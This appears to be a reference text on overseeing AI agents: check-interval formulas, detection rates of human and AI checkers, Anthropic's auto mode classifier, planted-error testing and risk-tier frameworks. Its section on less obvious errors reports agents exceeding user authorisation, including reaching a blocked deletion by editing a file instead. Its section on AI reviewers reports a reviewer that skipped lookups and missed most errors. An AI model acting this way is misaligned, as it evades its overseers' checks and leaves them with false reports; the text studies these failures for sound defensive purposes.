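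An agent with 99% reliability still needs checks along the way if its task is long enough. With the simulation's basic timings of 10 seconds to confirm a result, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one, the square-root formula gives an interval of roughly 12 steps between checks. A 16-step task is therefore too short for a second check to save more time than it takes, while a 160-step task would need about a dozen checks.

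### Choosing a share of actions to review

Some deployers decide what proportion of an agent's actions to review instead of how often to look. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a model for that decision. Let a be the share of actions that no person reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action, and g the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The expected cost per action is

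r(1 − a) + g × a × (1 + βa)

where β measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If g is greater than r, people should review everything. If g is smaller, the best unreviewed share is (r − g) / (2βg), up to a maximum of 1.

The book works through three cases with β set to 1.5.

| Harm per action as a share of review cost | Best unreviewed share |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 8% |
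| Above 1 | 0% |

The book describes the harm in the first case as a third of the review cost, but 78% is the correct answer for a ratio of 0.3. A ratio of exactly one third would give 67%, which means reviewing a third of all actions instead of about a fifth. The model is this sensitive to its inputs, which Darapaneni and colleagues say nobody has estimated for a real agent. They present the model as an illustration of the trade-off.

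The model also leaves out time. Reviewing 22% of the supplier agent's actions could mean examining a sample every two hours or reading the last 440 actions in the morning, and the model treats both the same. The interval formula distinguishes between them but doesn't give the number of actions to examine at each check, so a deployer that samples needs to determine both the interval and the sample size. A smaller sample takes less effort to review but lowers the check's detection rate, and the formula for imperfect checks can include both effects.

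### What the formulas cannot handle

The interval formula doesn't work for irreversible harm. When the damage doesn't grow with time, as with a permanently deleted file, h is zero and the formula gives an infinite interval. Such actions need a check beforehand. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying agents, proposes identifying the few dangerous parts of a long plan, such as deletions and payments, and verifying them separately. A deployer can do this and check the remaining actions on an interval schedule.

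An unknown error rate causes a similar problem. A new agent with no recorded errors seems to have a rate of zero, which also gives an infinite interval. The company has to put the average of the plausible rates into the formula instead, because the expected damage is proportional to the error rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.01. The average is 0.00505, which gives an interval of about 141 actions. That is much closer to the 100 actions that suit the higher rate than to the 1,000 that suit the lower one, so until the company has better data, it should check the agent almost as often as if the higher rate were correct.

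The formula also undervalues early checks when an agent's errors share a cause, because it counts only the damage from errors that have already happened. If the agent has lost one of its instructions, for example, the first check that finds a bad merger can prevent all later bad mergers, provided someone restores the instruction.

Catastrophic losses are harder still to handle, because the formula minimises an average. That makes sense for losses a company can absorb many times over. But suppose one in 1,000 of the supplier agent's errors would bankrupt the company if it went unnoticed for more than 300 actions. With a check every 447 actions, about a third of errors last that long. At one error a night, the company would have about an 11% chance of going bankrupt within a year.

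Checking every 300 actions would remove that risk if the checks caught every error, and it would cost only about $30 a night more than the cheapest schedule. The company should therefore calculate both the cheapest interval and the longest delay it could survive, and use the shorter one. If its checks miss errors, even the shorter interval leaves some of the risk, and the company may have to remove the agent's access to whatever could cause the loss.

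## Choosing a checker that catches errors

A deployer can have a person approve each action or review a finished stretch of work, run automated tests, use a second AI model, or bring in an outside auditor. In recent tests, detection rates ranged from about 5% to 100%. Much of the difference came from what evidence the checker saw and how long it had been working.

### People approving single actions

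Anthropic published the largest test of human approval in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on most plans. Auto mode is the classifier that screens Claude Code's actions. For the test, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

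The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. If the supplier agent asked for approval before every action, a clerk would reach the 50th prompt in 15 minutes.

Users rarely object to individual actions in ordinary use either. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Some users probably reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because they caught an error, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

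Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action (7 or more on Anthropic's harm scale) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

This evidence has limits. The testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than someone guarding a live database. The experiment covered only obviously dangerous commands, not less obvious errors such as wrongly merging two supplier records. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it did not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. The comparison of real sessions is observational, so people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all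 sessions.

Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these limits to explain fully. In a blog post reviewing the results, software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

Willison also wanted independent confirmation that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the result is stronger evidence that the models resist these attacks than that the checker stops them.

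### Auto mode on less obvious errors

Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

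Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests that make the user's goal clear but leave open which items the agent may touch or how much risk it may take. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 74% to 87%).

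This was partly because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside its project without review, so 37% of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did examine, and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues don't regard this as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made their tasks ambiguous. They also tested the version available in April. Anthropic has since hardened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, reducing its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. A deployer could therefore see auto mode detect 89% or 19% of errors, depending on the kind of error. An instruction such as "remove outdated suppliers" is much closer to Ji's tasks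 than to the commands in Anthropic's experiment.

Another weakness is that a command's text may not show what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that also destroys a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

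Wu and colleagues' alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. It then gives a separate AI model a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if that model rejects them. When they replaced auto mode with Caper, harm fell to 6.9%. Both systems used the same OpenAI model as the judge, so the difference came from the evidence the judge received. They therefore tested auto mode's design without Anthropic's own classifier model.

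A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. When the judge saw the whole conversation but no report of effects, it let only 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it let 7.8% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. The supplier company could do the same by letting the agent merge records in a copy of the database and showing the checker which fields changed. This approach would not work for irreversible actions such as sending emails.

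### People reviewing finished work

People have more information when they review a finished stretch of an agent's work than when they review a single command, but they still miss many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how to show people the work of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI.

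In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study tried three ways of summarising the work. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is only suggestive. When explaining why they accepted a wrong answer, participants often wrote that the process looked reasonable.

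The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence for them. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each display. Those who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. These effects are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants, and the interval for the time saving includes zero.

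The false confidence may have come from the green check marks that the new display put beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer still saw a check mark.

Human review is also slow. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at a company, found that reviewers took about 10 minutes to decide whether an automated warning pointed to a real bug, or about 3 minutes with an AI-written explanation. A company that adopts such explanations should measure whether its reviewers also start to accept more wrong ones.

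How much a reviewer finds depends on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for ships and submarines. If finding an error takes an average of κ minutes, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

If a clerk takes 10 minutes on average to find a bad merger, a 10-minute check catches 63% of them, a 20-minute check 86% and a 30-minute check 95%. A company that quotes a detection rate for its clerk therefore also needs to state how long each check takes.

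### Automated tests and AI reviewers

Automated tests are the most reliable checkers for errors that someone has anticipated. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) describes fixed programs that look for specific defects in medical papers. In a test with 27 planted defects, the programs found all 27 and raised no false alarms on clean papers, while an AI reviewer with a general prompt found 11. The AI did well where the text revealed the problem, finding five of six misnamed reporting guidelines, but it found only one of five errors in computer code.

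This comparison favours the programs because the planted defects were of the kinds they were built to detect. A program that flags every merger of companies with different tax numbers will do so consistently however many records it checks, but it will miss the agent's mistaken merger of two branches that share a tax number.

AI reviewers can look for errors that nobody has listed in advance. In a code review benchmark, *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), models on average found more than half of major and critical defects but far fewer minor ones. They also had trouble keeping track of defects over several rounds of review, and often reported a defect as new after a programmer had already fixed it. An AI that checks the supplier records every two hours should therefore get a list of what earlier checks found.

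Lijo studied how much effort an AI reviewer makes. In 540 sessions, Claude models wrote or reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' official filings. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one figure at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes spent and each uncaught error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

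Lijo first told the reviewer the true error rate, which was 2% or higher. In 96% of these reviews, the reviewer looked up either none of the figures or all of them. It mostly checked none when the error rate was 2%, and always checked all of them when the rate was 10% or higher. Partial checks would have been useful, since in a separate test a single lookup caught about a third of the errors and three lookups caught about half.

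Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs contained an error, when 30% did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer was given the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but still checked nothing.

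The experiment used one reviewer model whose instructions stated explicit costs, so other reviewers may behave differently. But it shows that a capable checker can miss nearly every error because it doesn't look up the records. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. A deployer should therefore specify which records an AI reviewer must open, and log whether it opened them.

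### Why separate checkers miss the same errors

Agreement among many AI reviewers is also weak evidence. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a study of AI systems that hunt for security flaws, more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a reported flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against it. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

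Agents are particularly unreliable judges of their own work. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the agent what its command has changed and lets it undo those changes. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs. Of the other 36 runs, 33 ended in harm, even though the agent had seen what its command changed.

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary does not see what the agent overlooked. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin's first study asked for a pizza and read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained only two, which even a careful reading of the log would not have revealed.

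Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it that a bad action is fine. The classifier did worse when Anthropic also showed it the agent's messages and the results of its actions. The classifier Anthropic described was itself a Claude model, so its independence came mostly from what it was shown. Lijo's results suggest withholding the agent's track record as well, since warning the reviewer not to rely on it had so little effect.

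Even people and software can miss the same errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers rejected 14.6% of the commands auto mode blocked, but only 6 (5.2%) of the 116 it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as harmful. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

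### Comparing detection, cost and independence

The detection rates below come from different tasks, so they show what each checker can do and not which one is best in general.

| Checker | Detection rate | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approving single actions | 13.6% of dangerous commands (Anthropic) | An interruption for every action | Low if the person sees only the agent's request |
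| Person reviewing finished work | 54% of wrong answers (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | About 4 minutes per answer | High if the person consults outside sources |
| Automated tests | 27 of 27 planted defects (*Deterministic Integrity Gates*) | Work to write, then almost nothing | High, but only for anticipated errors |
| Second AI model | 32% with one lookup, 100% with nine (Lijo) | About 2 cents per session | Low with the same model and evidence |
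| Outside auditor | Not measured in these studies | Usually the highest | High if the auditor has the raw logs |

Passi and Singh recommend that deployers obtain access to incident records and independent review, but give no detection rate for auditors. Auditors work after the run and can find only what the logs contain. Unless the law requires a full audit, a company may benefit more from having auditors test its everyday checkers than from having them search for individual errors.

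To compare two checkers, a deployer can combine cost and detection rate in one number. With the best interval for each checker, the total cost of checks and damage rises with the square root of

c × (1/d − 1/2)

where c is the cost of a check and d is its detection rate. A $40 check by a clerk who catches 80% of errors scores 30. A $2 check by an AI model that catches only 20% scores 9, which looks much better. The supplier company would run the AI check every 33 actions and pay about $240 a night, compared with $438 for the clerk.

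But this assumes that each check has an independent 20% chance of finding an error that earlier checks missed. If the AI model always misses the same 80% of errors, those errors continue until a full check in the morning and cost $640 a night, bringing the total to about $676, not counting the morning check.

A sensible set of checks for the supplier agent would be a program that compares every merger with the official register, a clerk who reviews the doubtful cases in batches, and a person who approves any change to bank details before a payment. Each would look at different evidence. A second AI model could sort the doubtful cases, with instructions to open the original records each time.

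### How checking wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the drop in people's performance results from how developers build agents, and summarise the effect as "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for approval repeatedly and are usually right, so people start approving out of habit. Over months, people also lose practice at the work itself, and with it the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake.

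The argument builds on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on the "irony of automation". She argued that the better an automatic system works, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. Passi and Singh similarly warn that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on people's approvals, tired reviewers may teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

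Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. The evidence is stronger for fatigue within a session than for lasting loss of skill. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits fatigue, but nobody followed those testers for months. Much of the evidence for lasting skill loss comes from other uses of AI and automation.

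Their remedies are for both developers and deployers. Developers can make agents present related actions in batches, use programs to check whatever needs no judgment, and have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Deployers can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval. For example, the supplier company shouldn't ask a manager who has a target for cleaned-up records to approve the mergers.

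Mitchell and colleagues propose these measures but don't test them together. Breaks and batches take little effort, so they're reasonable to try without much proof. Recording a view first takes longer, so it makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo.

### Measuring a checker with planted errors

A published detection rate can't replace testing the checker on the company's own work. The most direct method is to plant known errors and count how many the checker finds. The practice has precedents in software. According to *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), Meta has a system that inserts faults into Meta's production code and generates tests that catch them.

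For the supplier company, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Someone who doesn't do the checking collects real errors from past runs, such as the 16 from the review of 40,000 actions, and makes variations of them. Invented errors tend to be too easy.
2. For each planted error, the same person prepares a harmless twin, such as a correct merger of two companies with similar names. The share of twins that the checker rejects is its false-alarm rate.
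3. They plant both in a copy of the records that the checker will examine, so that a missed error can't reach a real payment, and keep a list of every one.
4. The checker works as usual, without knowing which records are planted. Some planted errors should appear early in a session and some late, to reveal fatigue.
5. The company divides the number found by the number planted, separately for each type of error, and weights the results by how common each type is in real work.

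Telling reviewers that planted errors exist is fair and probably keeps them alert, as long as they don't know when to expect one. The errors should also be rare. Lijo cites research on visual search that found people often miss things that seldom appear. A clerk who finds an error in every tenth record will look harder than one who normally finds errors in fewer than one record in a hundred, so a test with too many errors will overstate the detection rate. The company could plant two a night, for a total of 50 after 25 nights.

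Fifty errors are enough for a rough estimate of the clerk's detection rate. If the clerk finds 40 of them, the rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. If the clerk finds 8 out of 10, the rate is also 80%, but the interval is 49% to 94%. The result also affects the company's estimated error rate, which assumes that its review caught 80% of errors. If the review caught 67%, the error rate is 0.0006 instead of 0.0005.

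A checker's catch rate for each type of error can matter more than its average. In Lijo's experiment, the reviewer caught 89% of planted errors in which the brief gave another company's figure, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. If the company planted only the easiest kind, it would badly overestimate how many errors its checker catches.

Real errors can also be used to estimate a checker's detection rate. Suppose a clerk and a program examine the same records separately, and the clerk finds 8 of the 10 errors the program finds. This suggests that the clerk detects about 80% of errors. The method works only if the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated. If both overlook the same errors, the estimate will be too high, so it is best to use it alongside planted errors.

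The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent, the checker or the display, because any of these changes can affect which errors get through.

### Signs that a checker is failing

Between tests, approval logs can give an early warning that reviewers may have stopped reading. The most familiar sign is near-total approval, but a careful reviewer can produce that too. The supplier agent makes one harmful error in 2,000 actions, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95% of them. Claude Code's 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove by itself that users have stopped reading. The approval rate for planted errors is much more informative, since it should be close to zero.

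Mitchell and colleagues suggest several other signs to watch for:

- Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same.
- Reviews of complicated work take no longer than reviews of simple work.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less, although the agent hasn't changed.
- The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes are high.

Suppose the supplier company's clerk spent 20 minutes on each check in the first month and spends 6 minutes in the third, with the same number of mergers. The clerk may have become faster. But if finding a bad merger takes 10 minutes on average, the formula for search time predicts that the detection rate has fallen from 86% to 45%. Planting a few errors would show which explanation is right.

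For an AI reviewer, the corresponding sign is that it opens fewer original records. Lijo's reviewer wrote sensible comments about the unverified track record even in sessions where it looked up nothing, so the number of lookups was a better guide than the written review.

When a reviewer misses planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues recommend a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure loses its value once people work to satisfy it. If a company rewards long reviews, reviewers may leave the review window open while they do something else. The results are more useful for deciding when to relieve a reviewer or redesign a check than for rating employees.

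## Sorting agents into risk tiers and assigning checks to each

The supplier company can calculate its check interval because it has one agent and has reviewed 40,000 of that agent's past actions. A large organisation may have hundreds of agents, many of them new, and not know the error rate or the cost of delay for most of them. Such organisations usually sort agents into risk tiers. A risk tier is a class of agents or tasks that get the same minimum checks.

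### What tiers gain and lose

A single check interval for a whole tier will be wrong for most of its agents, but the square root in the interval formula limits the loss. Suppose the error rate times the damage per action is 16 times as high for the riskiest agent in a tier as for the safest, and a check costs the same for both. The safest agent's best interval is then four times as long as the riskiest agent's. An interval twice as long as the riskiest agent's best, and so half as long as the safest agent's, costs each of them 25% more than its minimum. If the organisation sets the interval to suit the riskiest agent, the safest one costs about 2.1 times its minimum.

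Tiers also cover cases the formula can't handle, such as irreversible actions and agents with no track record. Someone outside the team can verify a tier by looking at the agent's tools and permissions, which is much easier than verifying an estimated error rate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a framework for an agent's whole life cycle, has the deployer set the tier in the specification, before anyone designs the agent. Agents in the framework's critical tier, such as those used in clinical care, need a formal safety analysis and independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the system fail.

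Many tiering methods start from an autonomy level, which rates how much an agent decides and does without a person. The published autonomy scales measure quite different things.

### Scales based on the person's role

Many schemes for sorting AI agents into tiers are modeled on one for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, ranks driving automation by how a person and the system divide the work, from Level 0, where the person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the system can drive wherever a person could. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system can bring itself to a safe stop, but it works only under limited conditions.

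SAE J3016 doesn't use running time to set a vehicle's level of driving automation. The standard covers only "sustained" driving, but that means continuing to drive between and through external events, with no minimum time. A Level 4 shuttle is Level 4 whether it runs for ten minutes or all day.

Level 3 driving automation is a poor model for agents. A car can often detect that it is about to leave the conditions it was built for and request help. A supplier agent that mistakenly merges two companies' records hasn't detected a problem, so it has no reason to request help. The levels also describe the role a person is supposed to play. SAE International explains that a driver who neglects to watch the road is still the driver. Likewise, an agent's level doesn't change when its human approver stops reading the requests.

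Feng, McDonald and Zhang apply the idea to agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which defines five levels by the user's role:

- As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives advice and feedback while the agent leads.
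- As an approver, the user responds only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

The supplier agent is at the fourth level if it asks permission for some mergers. The paper treats an agent's level as a design choice, so a developer can build a very capable agent that consults its user before every action.

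Roboticists often define autonomy as operating without a human operator "for a protracted period of time". Feng and colleagues start from that definition but drop the time requirement. Their descriptions of the third and fifth autonomy levels mention long time horizons but give no number, and an agent that needs approval every five minutes has the same level as one that needs it every five days.

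One proposal for measuring an agent's level is to run it on test tasks with no help, then with approvals only, then with advice, and so on until it reaches a set success rate. Its level is the highest one at which it passes. This would show how much help the agent needs, but not how often to check it.

### Scales that add impact, permission or code

Ranking agents only by the person's role leaves out what the agents can affect. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on autonomy, efficacy, the complexity of their goals, and the range of their skills. Autonomy has six grades adapted from the levels of driving automation. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 out of 5 for autonomy and 4 for efficacy, while AlphaGo, the Go-playing program,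 scores 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy because it can't affect anything outside the game.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel account for time only indirectly. They suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured against human effort. This measure is close to METR's time horizon and has the same drawback here, because a night of easy corrections would count as low complexity.

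The efficacy ratings also don't fit office agents well. They distinguish between simulated environments, physical ones and "mediated" ones, where the agent affects the world only through people. The supplier agent fits none of these categories because it writes directly to a live database.

Other scales rate an agent's capability separately from the autonomy it is allowed. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5, which sets the highest autonomy they could allow. They then choose an allowed level from A1 to A5, based on the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the actions and who is accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where a person starts every task, the agent needs a redesign.

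ExxonMobil gives two agent systems one level less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of open-ended work (C4), but a faulty repair can corrupt other data, so a person supervises it and approves consequential actions (A3). The other analyses oil-field reports and could carry out tasks itself (C3), but it only gives advice (A2) because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well is irreversible.

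Duration is not an input to the method, but it seems to have influenced the design of the data system. Its developers limited each component to three or four reasoning steps because language models are less reliable over longer chains, but the scale has no way to record that limit.

Evaluators can also rate an agent's autonomy without running it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They rated each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it works in, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how well people can observe it. Seven got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user.

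Three researchers scored the applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add their own tools. It still takes little effort to inspect the code and see whether it limits the number of rounds an agent may take. Of the five attributes, this is the closest to a measure of running time. Three applications had no limit. But limits of 10 and 10,000 rounds both count as "bounded", so a deployer should record the number as well as the rating.

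| Scale | What it measures | Whether running time enters |
|---|---|---|
| J3016 (SAE International) | How a person and a system divide the driving | No |
| Five user roles (*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*) | How far the agent is designed to work without its user | Only in descriptions |
| Four-part profile (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Only as a sign of goal complexity |
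| Allowed and possible autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) | What the agent may do, and what it can do | No |
| Code inspection (Cihon and colleagues) | Possible impact and oversight, as written in the code | Only as whether a limit exists |

Most newer scales also leave out time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has five levels, from observing to delegating work to other agents, and none depends on how long the agent runs. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, list "temporal coherence" separately from autonomy, but they use the term to mean how consistent an agent's memory and intentions are.

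One exception is *Recursive Governance* (2026), a method for scoring agent risk. At the third of its five autonomy levels, a person reviews the agent's logs daily. This sets a check interval, but in days rather than actions, so an agent that takes 200 actions a day gets the same level as one that takes 20,000.

### A full tiering method: TrustX ARC

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a procedure for turning a description of an agent into a list of controls. The user first records what kind of agent it is and answers six questions about whether it counts as an agent. Those answers don't affect the tier. The user then picks one of the five user roles and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions.

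Here is one plausible set of scores for the supplier agent's overnight run.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | Nobody watches in real time |
| Decision scope | 1 | It decides only about supplier records |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | One wrong merger can affect later records |
| Action authority | 2 | It edits records but can't make payments |
| System reach | 1 | It uses one internal database |
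| Blast radius | 2 | Errors reach the purchasing and payments staff |
| Persistence | 2 | It remembers the current session |
| Reversibility | 2 | Staff can undo most of its actions |
| Control authority | 1 | It doesn't direct other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | The records are confidential |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | It doesn't combine data in revealing ways |
| Data egress paths | 1 | It can't send data outside the company |

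The total is 20 and the average is 1.67. Three rules then decide the tier:

- An agent is in Tier 1 (low risk) if every score is 1.
- It is in Tier 2 (medium) if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. The third and fourth user roles also lift borderline cases into this tier.
- It is in Tier 3 (high) if any score is 3 or the user is only an observer.

The supplier agent is in Tier 3 because of its autonomy score. Liu and colleagues designed the method so that eleven low scores can't offset one high score. Under these rules, averaging the scores never changes the tier, although they say it helps separate low risk from medium. If every score is 1, the average is 1, and if any score is higher, the highest score already determines the tier.

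Each tier comes with examples of controls. Tier 1 has documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on the agent's behaviour, a way to shut it down and closer monitoring. Tier 3 calls for third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require board approval. A final checklist, with items such as personal data and financial transactions, affects which controls ARC recommends but not the tier.

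A board vote seems excessive for an agent that tidies supplier addresses, yet the list doesn't include checking the records every two hours. Adding those checks might not change the agent's tier. An agent scores 2 for autonomy if a person can intervene while it acts and 3 if it has no real-time oversight, and it's unclear which score applies when a clerk checks every two hours.

Running time has no effect on the score. Temporal coupling comes closest, but it depends on whether actions form chains or loops, so a five-minute chain scores the same as a five-day one. ARC's extension for coding assistants has a category for agents that carry out workflows of 30 minutes or more, but the score doesn't use it.

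The published examples also show how much an agent's tier depends on who scores it. Liu and colleagues score seven typical agents and place four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a tool that only suggests code is in Tier 2. The transaction agent is in Tier 2 as well, with a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. But Liu and colleagues describe such agents as executing purchases and payments. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would put the agent in Tier 3. They acknowledge subjective scoring as a main limitation. Having two people score each agent separately would catch some of these differences.

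ARC is most useful as a list of questions, because a team that answers all twelve is unlikely to overlook a shared database or a permanent deletion. The team then needs a second step to turn its answers into a schedule of checks.

### A grid of duration against cost

The grid below is this reference's own synthesis of the evidence on errors, costs and checkers. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It combines plan review, approval of irreversible actions and interval checks with three other kinds of check:

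- For automatic stops, a program watches every action and halts the run when the agent passes a limit.
- For final acceptance, someone compares the results with outside evidence before anyone relies on them.
- In later sampling, the organisation examines a share of accepted work again to find out what the other checks miss.

| Time unattended without these checks | Errors stay small | Errors grow until someone finds them | Errors are severe or irreversible |
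|---|---|---|---|
| Up to an hour | After: final acceptance, later sampling | During: automatic stops. After: final acceptance, later sampling | Before: plan review. During: approval of irreversible actions, automatic stops. After: final acceptance, later sampling |
| Up to a day | During: automatic stops. After: final acceptance, later sampling | Before: plan review. During: approval of any irreversible actions, interval checks, automatic stops. After: final acceptance, later sampling | As in the cell to the left, with intervals no longer than the longest delay the organisation could survive |
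| More than a day | Before: plan review. During: a daily check, automatic stops. After: final acceptance, later sampling | As for a day, with acceptance of each stage before the next one starts | Not as one run. Split the work into runs of a day or less, each with the checks in the cell above |

The checks come earlier towards the right, because finding a severe error afterwards doesn't help much. There are more checks further down, because errors have longer to spread and the agent has more chances to lose an instruction.

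The tier boundaries are based on people's attention. After an hour, whoever gave the agent its task probably still remembers what they wanted. A run of more than a day outlasts any one person's shift. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov et al., 2026) plots autonomy and length on separate axes and identifies four limits that a long run can outlast: the model's context window, the life of the software process, the time between a person's check-ins, and the time until some component fails. A deployer whose agents cross these limits sooner should move the boundaries.

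The times assume an agent about as fast as the supplier agent, which takes 200 actions an hour. An agent ten times as fast does in one hour what the supplier agent does in ten, so it belongs in the second row.

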